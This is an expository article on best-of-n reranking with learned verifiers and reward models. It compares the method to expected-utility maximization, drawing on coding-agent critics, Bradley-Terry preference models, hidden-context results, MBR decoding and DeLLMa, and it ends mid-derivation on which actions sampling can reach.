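# Best-of-n reranking with learned verifiers as a decision rule

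## What is best-of-n reranking, and what does a verifier score?

Best-of-n reranking chooses one of several outputs from a language model. A program samples n outputs for the same task, a second model, called a verifier, gives each output a score, and the program keeps the output with the highest score. Developers use the method for mathematics problems, question answering and software agents, and it requires no further training of the model that writes the outputs. When the output is an action, such as a change to a codebase, the method is also a decision rule. Its last step then closely resembles the textbook rule in decision theory that a rational agent should take the action with the highest expected utility.

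The coding agent OpenHands provides an example of best-of-n reranking. In April 2025 its developers ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues from Python projects, where unit tests decide whether a fix counts. Xingyao Wang describes the procedure in OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked on each issue several times at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes repeated runs differ. Each run produced a patch (a proposed edit to the code), and a separate "critic" model scored the run. The developers discarded patches that failed regression tests, which check that existing features still work, or reproduction tests, which check that the reported bug is gone. They then submitted the highest-scoring patch that remained. The agent solved 60.6% of the benchmark with one run per issue,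 and 66.4% with five runs and this selection procedure.

### The algorithm

Without the test filter, the whole method fits in four lines:

```
candidates = [sample(π₀, task) for i in 1..n]
scores     = [verifier(task, a) for a in candidates]
best       = argmax(scores)        # position of the largest score
carry_out(candidates[best])
```

The program draws n independent samples from the proposal distribution π₀, a probability distribution over actions. π₀ is usually defined by a language model together with its prompt and sampling settings, so changing the prompt changes π₀. The n sampled actions form the candidate set. The verifier assigns a score s(a) to each candidate a, which is distinct from the candidate's actual quality.

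The third line computes the argmax, the input at which a function takes its largest value, which here is the candidate with the largest score. Ordinary code does this rather than either of the two models. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to all of them or doubling them doesn't change it. If n is 1, the line has no effect and the program acts on a single draw from π₀. OpenHands' test filter runs just before this line and shortens the list of candidates.

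In the OpenHands case, a "candidate" is a finished patch, produced after the agent has read files, edited them and run commands. The argmax only determines which patch to submit. An agent can also apply the same rule to each step, and an experimental version of OpenHands scored several possible next actions. However, steps that change the environment raise problems that finished patches do not.

### What the score estimates

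A verifier is any learned function that gives a candidate a numerical score. The score's meaning depends on what the verifier was trained to predict, which varies between verifiers.

The simplest kind of verifier is a correctness classifier. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known early one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They built it for GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade school word problems. They first fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on the training problems for two passes through the data. Then they sampled 100 solutions per training problem and labeled each one by whether its final answer was correct. Finally, they trained a second model on these labeled solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct.

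A model trained on zeros and ones should output a probability, because that minimizes its average error. Take all the candidates to which the classifier gives the same output f, and suppose that a fraction p of them is labeled correct. The average squared error on this group is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f = p. The logarithmic loss that developers commonly use for classifiers has its minimum at the same place. So a well-trained classifier outputs the fraction of such candidates that are labeled correct, at least on candidates like those in its training data. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and their procedure labels these as correct. The output therefore estimates how likely the final answer is to be right, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

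For many tasks there is no answer key. Nobody can look up whether a summary is correct, but people can say which of two summaries they prefer, and a reward model learns from such comparisons. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics for ranking competitors by the outcomes of their matches:

P(a preferred to b) = e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

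The right-hand form shows that only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of preference either way, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. To fit the model, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and minimized the average of

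−log σ(s(preferred summary) − s(other summary))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The loss is small when the preferred summary has much the higher score and grows as the order reverses. Their released dataset has 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A reward model's score of 1.7 is therefore not a probability and has no meaning on its own. If another candidate scores 0.7, the difference predicts how often the people who supplied the comparisons would pick the first candidate over the second, not how much better the first one is.

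A step-level value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer. Developers can't read this chance directly from the partial solution, so they estimate it by simulation to produce training targets. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the standard method. A language model, called the "completer", is given a problem and the first few steps of a solution, and continues from there to a final answer N times. The estimate is the fraction of continuations that end in the right answer, so if 6 out of 8 do, the value of the partial solution is 0.75. The value model can be trained on this fraction directly, without rounding it to 0 or 1. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 200,000 partial and complete solutions.

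The literature uses the name "process reward model" both for this and for a model that grades whether the current step is correct, so the two are easy to confuse. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes them and warns that a model meant to grade steps becomes a predictor of outcomes when its training data comes from simulation. A step with an arithmetic slip still has a high value if the completer nearly always repairs the slip later. A valid step can have a low value if it leads to an impractically long calculation. The value also depends on the completer, since a stronger one recovers from more bad starts.

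OpenHands' April 2025 critic is partly of this kind. Its developers ran unit tests on the finished work from each run in the training data and set the target for the last action to 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. The target for each earlier action was 0.99 times the target for the next action. An action fifty steps before the end of a successful run therefore has a target of about 0.61, and every action in a failed run has a target of 0. At the last action, the critic's score estimates the chance that the work passes every test, but at earlier actions it also depends on how many actions remain.

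Finally, a developer can skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model to grade the candidates, which is called using a model judge. The model writes its grade as text, following an instruction such as "rate this patch from 1 to 10". The procedure doesn't tie an 8 to a success rate or a margin of preference. According to *SWE-Replay* (2026), which reviews such methods for coding agents, overconfidence and miscalibration often skew models' quality scores. (Scores are miscalibrated if, for example, candidates given a 90% chance of success succeed 60% of the time.) OpenHands reports that earlier entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard generally relied on prompted judges and that its own trained critic worked better, but it gives no figures for the comparison.

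Learned verifiers differ from an exact check. A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean accepts a proof only if each line follows by the rules. An accepted proof is therefore valid, and the only remaining doubt is whether the formal statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. All accepted proofs are equally valid, so there is no score to maximize.

Unit tests lie somewhere in between. The computer runs them exactly, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong in a case that no test covers. *SWE-RM* (2025), which introduces a reward model for coding agents, argues for learned scores largely because tests cannot separate two patches that both pass or two that both fail, and because a developer first has to collect reliable tests. A learned score can separate such patches, but it is an estimate. *R2E-Gym* (2025) finds that tests and learned scores have complementary strengths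 and weaknesses, and gets better results by combining them. OpenHands also combined them, using tests to remove candidates and a score to rank the rest.

### Where the method came from

Sampling many outputs and ranking them with a trained model was already in use by 2020. Cobbe and colleagues credit a system by Nichols and colleagues from that year, which ranked story continuations with a model trained on human preferences. In a paper on summaries from the same year, Stiennon and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, which changes the summarizing model's weights until its outputs score well. They used best-of-n to study the scores, choosing the best of more and more samples by a given metric and asking people whether the chosen summaries were improving. Selection by ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, stopped improving the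 summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than selection by their reward models.

A year later, Cobbe and colleagues made best-of-n their main method. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score. On their full dataset, using a verifier improved on a fine-tuned model alone by about as much as making the model thirty times bigger. Performance rose with more samples up to about 400 and then began to fall, an early sign that a large n can hurt performance.

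The third paper, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), applied the method to a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links and collect quotations before answering a question. The researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers, using the same logistic formula as Stiennon and colleagues and counting ties as half a win for each side. They then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. They called this "rejection sampling (best-of-n)". The term "rejection sampling" still appears in papers, although in statistics it means a different procedure. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced after reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

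Nakano and colleagues offer several possible explanations for that gap, one of which is relevant to agents in general. The web is unpredictable, and a model that gets 64 attempts can visit many more sites, with the selection made after the results of each visit are known. This works because browsing changes little in the world, so the 63 discarded attempts use up little besides computing time.

### Systems of 2025 and 2026

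Large developers have since reported results with the same rule. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking*, released with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, describes sampling many independent chains of reasoning and choosing one without knowing the true answer. With the equivalent of 256 samples per question and a learned scoring model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a test of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Anthropic also tried majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no verifier. As the number of samples grew, accuracy kept rising with the scoring model after it had stopped rising with voting. Anthropic said the model it had just released to customers did not have this sampling and scoring feature.

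The clearest statement of the rule for coding is in the methodology notes of *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic's announcement of the model it released in September 2025. For its "high compute" result on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic sampled multiple attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the regression tests visible in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to select the best remaining attempt. This scored 82.0%, compared with 77.2% for single attempts. Apart from the origin of the scoring model, the procedure is the same as OpenHands'. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or the scoring model's training target, so outsiders can't tell from it what the 82.0% run was maximizing. The two percentages also don't separate the gain due to the scores from the gain due to the tests.

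OpenHands' later *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) isolates the effect of the scores by testing a new critic on SWE-bench Verified tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed. Picking one of eight runs at random solved 57.9% of these tasks, and picking the run with the highest critic score solved 73.8%. A perfect selector would have solved all of them, since each had at least one successful run, so the critic closed a little over a third of the gap between random and perfect selection. The gain must be smaller on the full benchmark, which includes tasks where selection makes no difference because every run succeeds or every run fails.

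The new critic also shows how much depends on the training target. Real projects often have no test suite that can establish whether the work was good, so the developers trained the critic on records of actual sessions between users and the agent. They used two later outcomes as labels, whether the project merged the agent's proposed change and whether the agent's code survived in the codebase. Only about 6% of the sessions' segments had the merge label and about 4% the survival label. Because so few segments had labels, the developers also had every segment annotated with 24 observable features, such as a misunderstood request or work beyond what the user requested, and trained the critic to predict these as well.

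*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) measures its critics by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Critics trained only on benchmark data scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on real outcomes, no better than the 0.5 expected from a coin flip. Training on merges raised the AUC to 0.58, and training on code survival raised it to 0.69, which is still a fairly weak signal. The paper explains that survival is the finer-grained label and easier to trace to a particular piece of the agent's work. All of these critics score the same kind of object, so any of them could be used in the second line of the pseudocode.

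OpenHands has built this critic into its development kit, where programmers can use it for reranking, and into its command-line tool. The tool accepts the first attempt whose score reaches a threshold. In the benchmark experiment, a similar rule needed 1.35 attempts on average and beat random choice by 17.7 points. But such a rule doesn't pick the highest-scoring of n attempts, so it can miss a better attempt that would have come later.

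### Expected utility

The standard against which to hold all this comes from decision theory. Let U be the true utility, a number for how good each possible outcome is by the lights of the designer or user. An action rarely guarantees one outcome, so its expected utility is the average of U over the outcomes it might have, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

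Suppose fixing a bug is worth 10, corrupting some data is worth −50, and doing nothing is worth 0. Patch A fixes the bug with probability 0.9 and otherwise corrupts the data, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Patch B fixes the bug with probability 0.7 and otherwise does nothing, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The textbook maximizer computes the expected utility of every available action and takes the action with the highest value, so it takes patch B even though patch A is more likely to fix the bug.

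Best-of-n reranking draws n samples from π₀ and picks the one with the highest verifier score, s(a). The textbook decision rule instead picks the action with the highest expected utility, EU(a), from all available actions. The verifier's score may be a probability of passing tests, a fitted preference or a grade from a prompted model, and the samples may not include the best available action.

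## When does picking the highest score maximize expected utility?

Best-of-n maximizes expected utility over the candidate set if the scores rank the candidates in the same order as their expected utilities. As a condition on the verifier, this is

s(a) = h(EU(a)) for every candidate a

where h is a strictly increasing function and is the same for all the candidates. A strictly increasing function preserves the order of the numbers it acts on, so the candidate with the largest s(a) also has the largest EU(a). The scores don't have to equal the expected utilities or use the same units.

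For a single decision, the verifier only needs to give the best candidate the highest score. But sampling produces a different candidate set each time, so a verifier that works for every set π₀ could produce must order every pair of actions correctly. Ties aside, for any finite number of actions, this is equivalent to the existence of a strictly increasing function h from expected utility to score, because h can map each action's expected utility to its score.

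The requirement that h be the same for every candidate is easy to violate. OpenHands' April 2025 critic learned from targets that are multiplied by 0.99 for each action still to come. An unfinished run with a 90% chance of success and fifty actions to go would ideally score about 0.54, while one with a 60% chance and five actions to go would score about 0.57. An argmax would therefore select the run that is less likely to succeed. If delay reduces utility at that rate, the discount belongs in the utility and the order is right. h can vary between tasks because the program never compares patches for different bugs, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model does no harm.

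### Order and risk

Best-of-n makes the same choice after any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as taking the logarithm of positive scores or replacing the scores with their ranks. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, turn this fact into a standard for reward models, which they call order consistency. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, they require for any two responses a and b that

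(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) · (r(a) − r(b)) > 0

so that the two differences always have the same sign. They conclude that a reward model for selecting outputs doesn't need to predict preference probabilities accurately, and they propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the same fact to measuring a reward model's error. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes their mean squared error but not which response best-of-n picks. They instead measure how often the scores and the true reward disagree about which of two random draws from π₀ is better, and count a tie in only one of them as half a disagreement.

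This freedom applies to an action's score after averaging over outcomes, not to the utilities of the outcomes themselves. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered in any weather. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains and is dry and free if it doesn't. The table gives two utility functions and the resulting expected utilities.

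| | Wet | Dry, encumbered | Dry, free | EU of taking it | EU of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| U′ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

Both functions rank the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility under the first, while leaving it does under the second. The only changes to U that never affect the choice are positive linear ones, which multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant.

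Transforming the finished scores therefore can't make best-of-n more cautious. The encyclopedia entry retells an example from Bernoulli (1738), in which a lottery ticket gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it. But suppose a pauper must choose between the ticket and 9,000 ducats in cash, and his utility is the square root of the money he ends up with. The ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20,000 ≈ 71 and the cash has a utility of √9,000 ≈ 95, so he should take the cash. A verifier that scores the options by expected money gives the ticket 10,000 and the cash 9,000. Taking the square roots of these scores gives 100 and 95, so best-of-n still picks the ticket. The square root has to act on each outcome before the averaging, so the attitude to risk must already be in the verifier or its training targets.

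Some common additions to best-of-n depend on more than the order of the scores. If a program accepts the first candidate above a threshold, shifting the scores can change which candidate it accepts. If it adds the scores of two verifiers, their relative scales affect the choice.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires

Ranking candidates by a single number produces preferences that are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, either one is preferred or they rank equally. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferences over a finite set of options need only these two properties to have an ordinal utility function, whose numbers convey only order. In this weak sense, best-of-n maximizes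 a utility function with any verifier, even one that scores patches by their length.

The theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s concerns expected utility and requires more. The agent must have preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to given outcomes with given probabilities. These preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two further axioms:

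- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a lottery that gives A with probability t and otherwise C is better than one that gives B with probability t and otherwise C.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function U on outcomes. U is unique except for its zero point and its unit.

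Lotteries make the distances between utilities meaningful. The encyclopedia's example is a traveler who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking alone doesn't determine where Bangkok's utility lies between the other two. If the traveler is also indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

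A verifier that outputs one number per action leaves out the outcomes and their probabilities. In *Expected utility agent*, Yudkowsky and alexei describe an action with a 50% chance of utility 20, a 25% chance of 35 and a 25% chance of 45, for an expected utility of 30. A perfect verifier could output 30 both for this action and for one that leads to utility 30 with certainty. The missing information doesn't affect the choice among the candidates, but it matters when circumstances change. If a new backup system makes corrupted data recoverable, a program that stores the probabilities P(o | a) and utilities U(o) separately needs only a new value for one outcome. A developer with a learned score has to retrain the verifier or change its prompt. The score also doesn't show how the verifier treats P(o | a), whose meaning causal and evidential decision theorists dispute.

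### Scores that estimate success

A correctness classifier meets the condition for some tasks. Let every success be worth 1, let p(a) be the probability that action a succeeds, and let c(a) be the average cost when it fails. Then

EU(a) = p(a) − (1 − p(a)) · c(a)

If c(a) has the same value c for every candidate, the right-hand side becomes (1 + c) · p(a) − c. This increases with p(a) as long as failure is worse than success, so choosing the candidate with the highest calibrated probability maximizes expected utility. GSM8K word problems fit this case because one wrong answer is about as bad as another.

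When some failures are worse than others, picking the highest score may not maximize expected utility, even if every probability is correct. Of patches A and B from the previous section, only A corrupts data when it fails. Suppose success now has a utility of 1 and corruption a utility of −20.

| | Score (probability of success) | Cost of failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.9 | 20 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 |
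| Patch B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |

The argmax selects patch A, although its expected utility is 1.8 lower. If a failure has utility −c, patch A's expected utility is 0.9 − 0.1c, so it is the better choice only if c is below 2. The classifier's training labels contain no information about c, because a patch that crashes at startup and one that deletes a customer's records both get a 0.

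Patch A is also worse than making no change, which has a utility of 0. But adding "make no change" to the candidate set wouldn't help, because it has no chance of fixing the bug, so an accurate classifier scores it 0 and ranks it last.

The same condition applies to step-level value models and critics trained on merged or surviving code, because they too predict whether something succeeds. Successes must also be equally valuable, but a merged one-line fix may be worth much less than a merged security patch.

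A developer who knows the stakes can label each past action with the utility of its outcome, such as 1, 0 or −20, and train the verifier to predict these labels with the smallest average squared error. As with the correctness classifier, the best prediction is the average label, so the score now estimates expected utility. This requires enough examples of rare disasters to estimate their frequency, but developers usually try to avoid collecting such examples.

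A prompted model judge can take stakes into account if the instruction mentions them. But the method doesn't ensure that the judge weighs them by their probabilities, so testing is needed to see whether its grades increase with expected utility.

### Scores learned from comparisons

When raters compare options after seeing their outcomes, a reward model trained on their preferences can give the highest score to an option that does not maximize expected utility. For example, a gamble that yields utility 1 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so it is worse than an option that yields 0 for certain. Raters who see the gamble's outcome prefer the gamble in the 60% of cases where it yields 1, and the sure option in the other 40%. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these preferences with a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in the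 gamble's favor, so best-of-n selects the gamble. The scores would be the same if the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 10, because the raters' preferences would not change.

If raters saw the odds and the stakes but not the result, they could choose the sure option every time, and the reward model would then learn to rank the options correctly.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result about such cases. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input. In the gamble, the hidden context is luck. It could also be the rater's identity or the criterion the rater applied. Let u(a, z) be the utility of option a in context z, and let p(a, b) be the probability, over random contexts, that a has a higher utility than b, with ties counting as half. The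 Borda count of an option is its average probability of winning:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ p(a, b), summed over all b in the set of options A

The name comes from a voting rule that produces the same ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks options exactly by their Borda counts. In the example, the gamble's count is (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55 and the sure option's is (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45, counting each option's tie with itself as 0.5.

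The proof assumes a finite set of options, comparisons between uniformly random pairs, unlimited data and a model that can represent any assignment of scores. It also assumes a penalty on large scores, which ensures the training problem has a single solution. Real datasets are limited, and their pairs usually come from a language model that produces some responses far more often than others. The theorem therefore covers an idealized case, but more data of the same kind won't remove the error it identifies.

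Borda count averages percentiles, not utilities. For each context z, let F_z(x) be the fraction of options with utility x or less. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that BC(a) is the average of F_z(u(a, z)) over contexts, while expected utility is the average of u(a, z). A percentile stays between 0 and 1 however good or bad the outcome is, so disasters and windfalls tend to have too little influence on the score.

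The error can also make a reward model undervalue risky options. In a synthetic experiment, the researchers numbered options from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 always had utility a, while an option from 0.8 upward had utility 2a or 0 with equal probability. Every option a therefore has expected utility a, so option 1 is the best. But a risky option loses to every safe one half the time, which gives option 1 a Borda count of only 0.55, compared with about 0.9 for options just below 0.8. The scores from standard preference learning closely followed the Borda count, so an argmax would choose a safe option even though option 1 has higher expected utility.

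If hidden context adds random noise to the utilities, independently and with the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions on the noise the learned order matches expected utility, so picking the highest score maximizes it. Careless mistakes by raters might fit this description. Uncertainty about the results of an agent's actions probably doesn't, because the consequences of deleting files vary more than those of reading them.

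Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of expected utilities from comparisons alone, even if the number of comparisons is unlimited. Suppose the possible loss in the gamble is 1 instead of 10. The expected utility is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the gamble is better than the sure option, but raters who see results still split 60 to 40. A deterministic method gives the same ranking in both cases because the data are the same, so it must be wrong in one of them. Numerical ratings avoid the problem because least-squares regression on utilities converges to the expected utility, but raters then have to use a consistent scale.

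Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a distribution of utilities for each response, so that a developer can be cautious when reducing the distribution to one score. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs of replies on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and on jailbreak prompts meant to elicit harmful replies. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. Ranking by the 1st percentile of the learned distribution reduced this to 13.4% in the more successful of two versions. Accuracy at predicting which of two replies raters found more helpful fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

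### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Some selection rules compute an expectation in code. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples N texts y₁, …, y_N from a language model and returns the one with the highest average utility when compared with the samples:

y_MBR = argmax over y in {y₁, …, y_N} of (1/N) · Σ u(y, yⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, N

Here u(y, yⱼ) measures how good y would be if yⱼ were the ideal answer, usually by how similar they are. The uncertainty is about which answer is ideal. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) explains that the average would ideally be taken over the distribution of answers people would give. Since nobody knows that distribution, the method uses the model's distribution instead and estimates the average from the N samples. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) extends the average to cover uncertainty about the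 model's weights.

If u is 1 when two texts give the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the average is the fraction of samples that agree with y, and MBR becomes majority voting. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that several other generation methods are special cases of MBR, although the papers that introduced them don't mention it. If u is instead a graded measure of similarity, MBR selects the most central sample (*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, 2024).

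Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, compared MBR with best-of-n using the same judge, Prometheus-2-7B, which graded responses from 1 to 5. They sampled 30 responses per instruction from each of five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For best-of-n, the judge graded each response alone, and for MBR it graded each response against the others as reference answers. The researchers measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports how often a response beats GPT-4's, and on MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of 10. The baseline was a single response from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

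| Average gain over greedy decoding | AlpacaEval 2.0 (percentage points) | MT-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, Prometheus judge | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| MBR, Prometheus judge | 3.62 | 0.28 |
| MBR, ROUGE (word overlap) | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| MBR, text-embedding similarity | −1.42 | 0.03 |

On MT-Bench, MBR also beat best-of-n with each of the five other judges. This is good evidence that agreement among samples helps a judge, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of computing an expectation. Judging is easier with a reference answer, and averaging 30 grades can separate responses that would tie on a five-point scale. The last row shows that a poor choice of u can make the result worse than no selection. GPT-4o evaluated the responses on both benchmarks, though Wu and colleagues also report a human study that supports its judgments.

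MBR doesn't solve the problem of the two patches. It averages over different views of the ideal text, but patch A is dangerous because of what happens after someone applies it. If most samples resemble patch A, MBR with a similarity measure will favor it.

### DeLLMa

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, designed a procedure that is much closer to the textbook rule. The user provides a goal, a list of possible actions and some background information. The procedure has four steps:

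1. A language model names unknown factors that could affect the goal and suggests a few values for each. A state θ is one combination of values.
2. The model rates each value on a six-level scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code converts the ratings to probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
3. The program samples states, pairs them with actions and asks the model to rank small batches of these pairs by how well they serve the goal. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the rankings gives a utility U(θ, a) for each pair.
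4. Code averages U(θ, a) over the sampled states for each action and returns the action with the highest average.

The final argmax is the same as in best-of-n, but here the numbers come from explicit states and probabilities. Each item the model ranks includes the state, so the state is no longer hidden context. A user can also inspect the forecasts and utilities to see why an action ranked first.

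Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on two kinds of decision. In the first, they gave GPT-4 parts of a September 2021 US Department of Agriculture report, along with price and yield statistics, and had it choose which fruit a farmer should plant. The correct choice was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. There were 120 problems, one for each set of two or more fruits from a list of seven. In the second, they gave it 24 months of prices for a set of stocks and had it choose one to hold through December 2023. DeLLMa's best configurations made the correct choice in 73.3% of the farming problems and 64.2% of the stock problems, compared with 33.3% and 35.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview with a direct prompt. On larger sets of fruits, the simpler prompting methods often did worse than random guessing.

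These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The farming problems all concern the same year, so a single fruit is the correct answer in every set that contains it, which is 63 of the 120. Choosing that fruit whenever it was available would be enough to score above 52%. GPT-4's forecast probabilities also seem to contribute little. In a test with fewer samples, replacing them with uniform probabilities reduced its accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.3%. The reduction for Claude 3 was larger, from 40.8% to 32.5%. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the tests don't show how newer models would perform with or without the procedure.

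Step 3 also has a theoretical weakness. Averaging over states requires utilities with meaningful distances, as the umbrella example shows, but the rankings provide only order. "Gain 1, no change, lose 10" and "gain 1, no change, lose 1" have the same order, even though the losses differ in size. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model does produce distances, but they reflect how consistently one item ranks above another, not how much better it is. Asking the model to compare lotteries, as in the example of the three cities, would provide the missing information. Liu and colleagues checked the order of the utilities against their own judgments. GPT-4's ordering matched theirs on 70.4% of pairs, and they agreed with each other on 77.5%.

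### Is a learned score a utility at all?

Treating a reward model's score as a utility is best justified under the assumptions that Sun and colleagues set out. They assume that each response has a definite true utility, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between a rater's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. These assumptions imply the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth reward function, a neural network's scores approach the true utilities up to an additive constant. Differences between such scores would be meaningful, which is more than best-of-n needs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general probabilistic one, again under specific assumptions about the distributions.

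These assumptions are plausible for a finished summary, which a rater can read in full, but less plausible for an action with uncertain results. A rater who sees one result of each action compares those results rather than the actions' expected utilities, and the variation this introduces doesn't have to follow a logistic distribution.

Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists when the only evidence is comparisons. They propose evaluating a selection rule by its win rate, the probability that its output beats a fresh draw from π₀. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal if the reward model makes few errors on pairs. They also show that few errors on pairs don't guarantee a high expected reward. The gamble, for example, has the better win rate because it beats the sure option 60% of the time, but it loses 3.4 on average. Win rate is a sensible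 standard for chatbot replies when the stakes are small and similar, but a poor one for actions that might destroy data.

Most reward models combine comparisons from many raters, so it is also unclear whose utility the score represents. According to the *Decision Theory* entry, a utility function derived from one person's preferences has no unit in common with another person's. Preferences alone therefore can't establish whether one rater's gain outweighs another's loss.

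Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%, the average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. Mentioning the grants therefore maximizes expected utility, but a reward model trained on the users' comparisons follows the majority and gives a higher score to leaving them out. The researchers don't claim that expected utility is always the better way to combine preferences, because it could give great influence to a small group with extreme preferences. They advise designers not to treat utilities learned from comparisons as expected utilities.

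## How far do the proposals limit the choice?

Expected-utility theory ranks a given list of actions, such as the walker's two options in the umbrella example. In best-of-n reranking, the options are random samples from π₀, so even a perfect verifier can only pick the best action sampled. How good that action is depends on π₀ and n, and a short probability calculation gives exact limits.

### Which actions the rule can reach

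Best-of-n never chooses an action that has probability zero under π₀, because the action can't enter the candidate set. Exact zeros mostly come from the sampling settings. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at least a tiny probability, so in principle it can write any text of the permitted length. But many programs exclude unlikely tokens. For example, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, so the model can't write any text that needs one of the excluded tokens.

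Most good actions have a small positive probability instead. Let S be any set of actions, and let p be the probability that one draw from π₀ lands in S. One draw misses S with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Best-of-n can only choose from S if at least one draw lands there, which gives

P(best-of-n chooses from S) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

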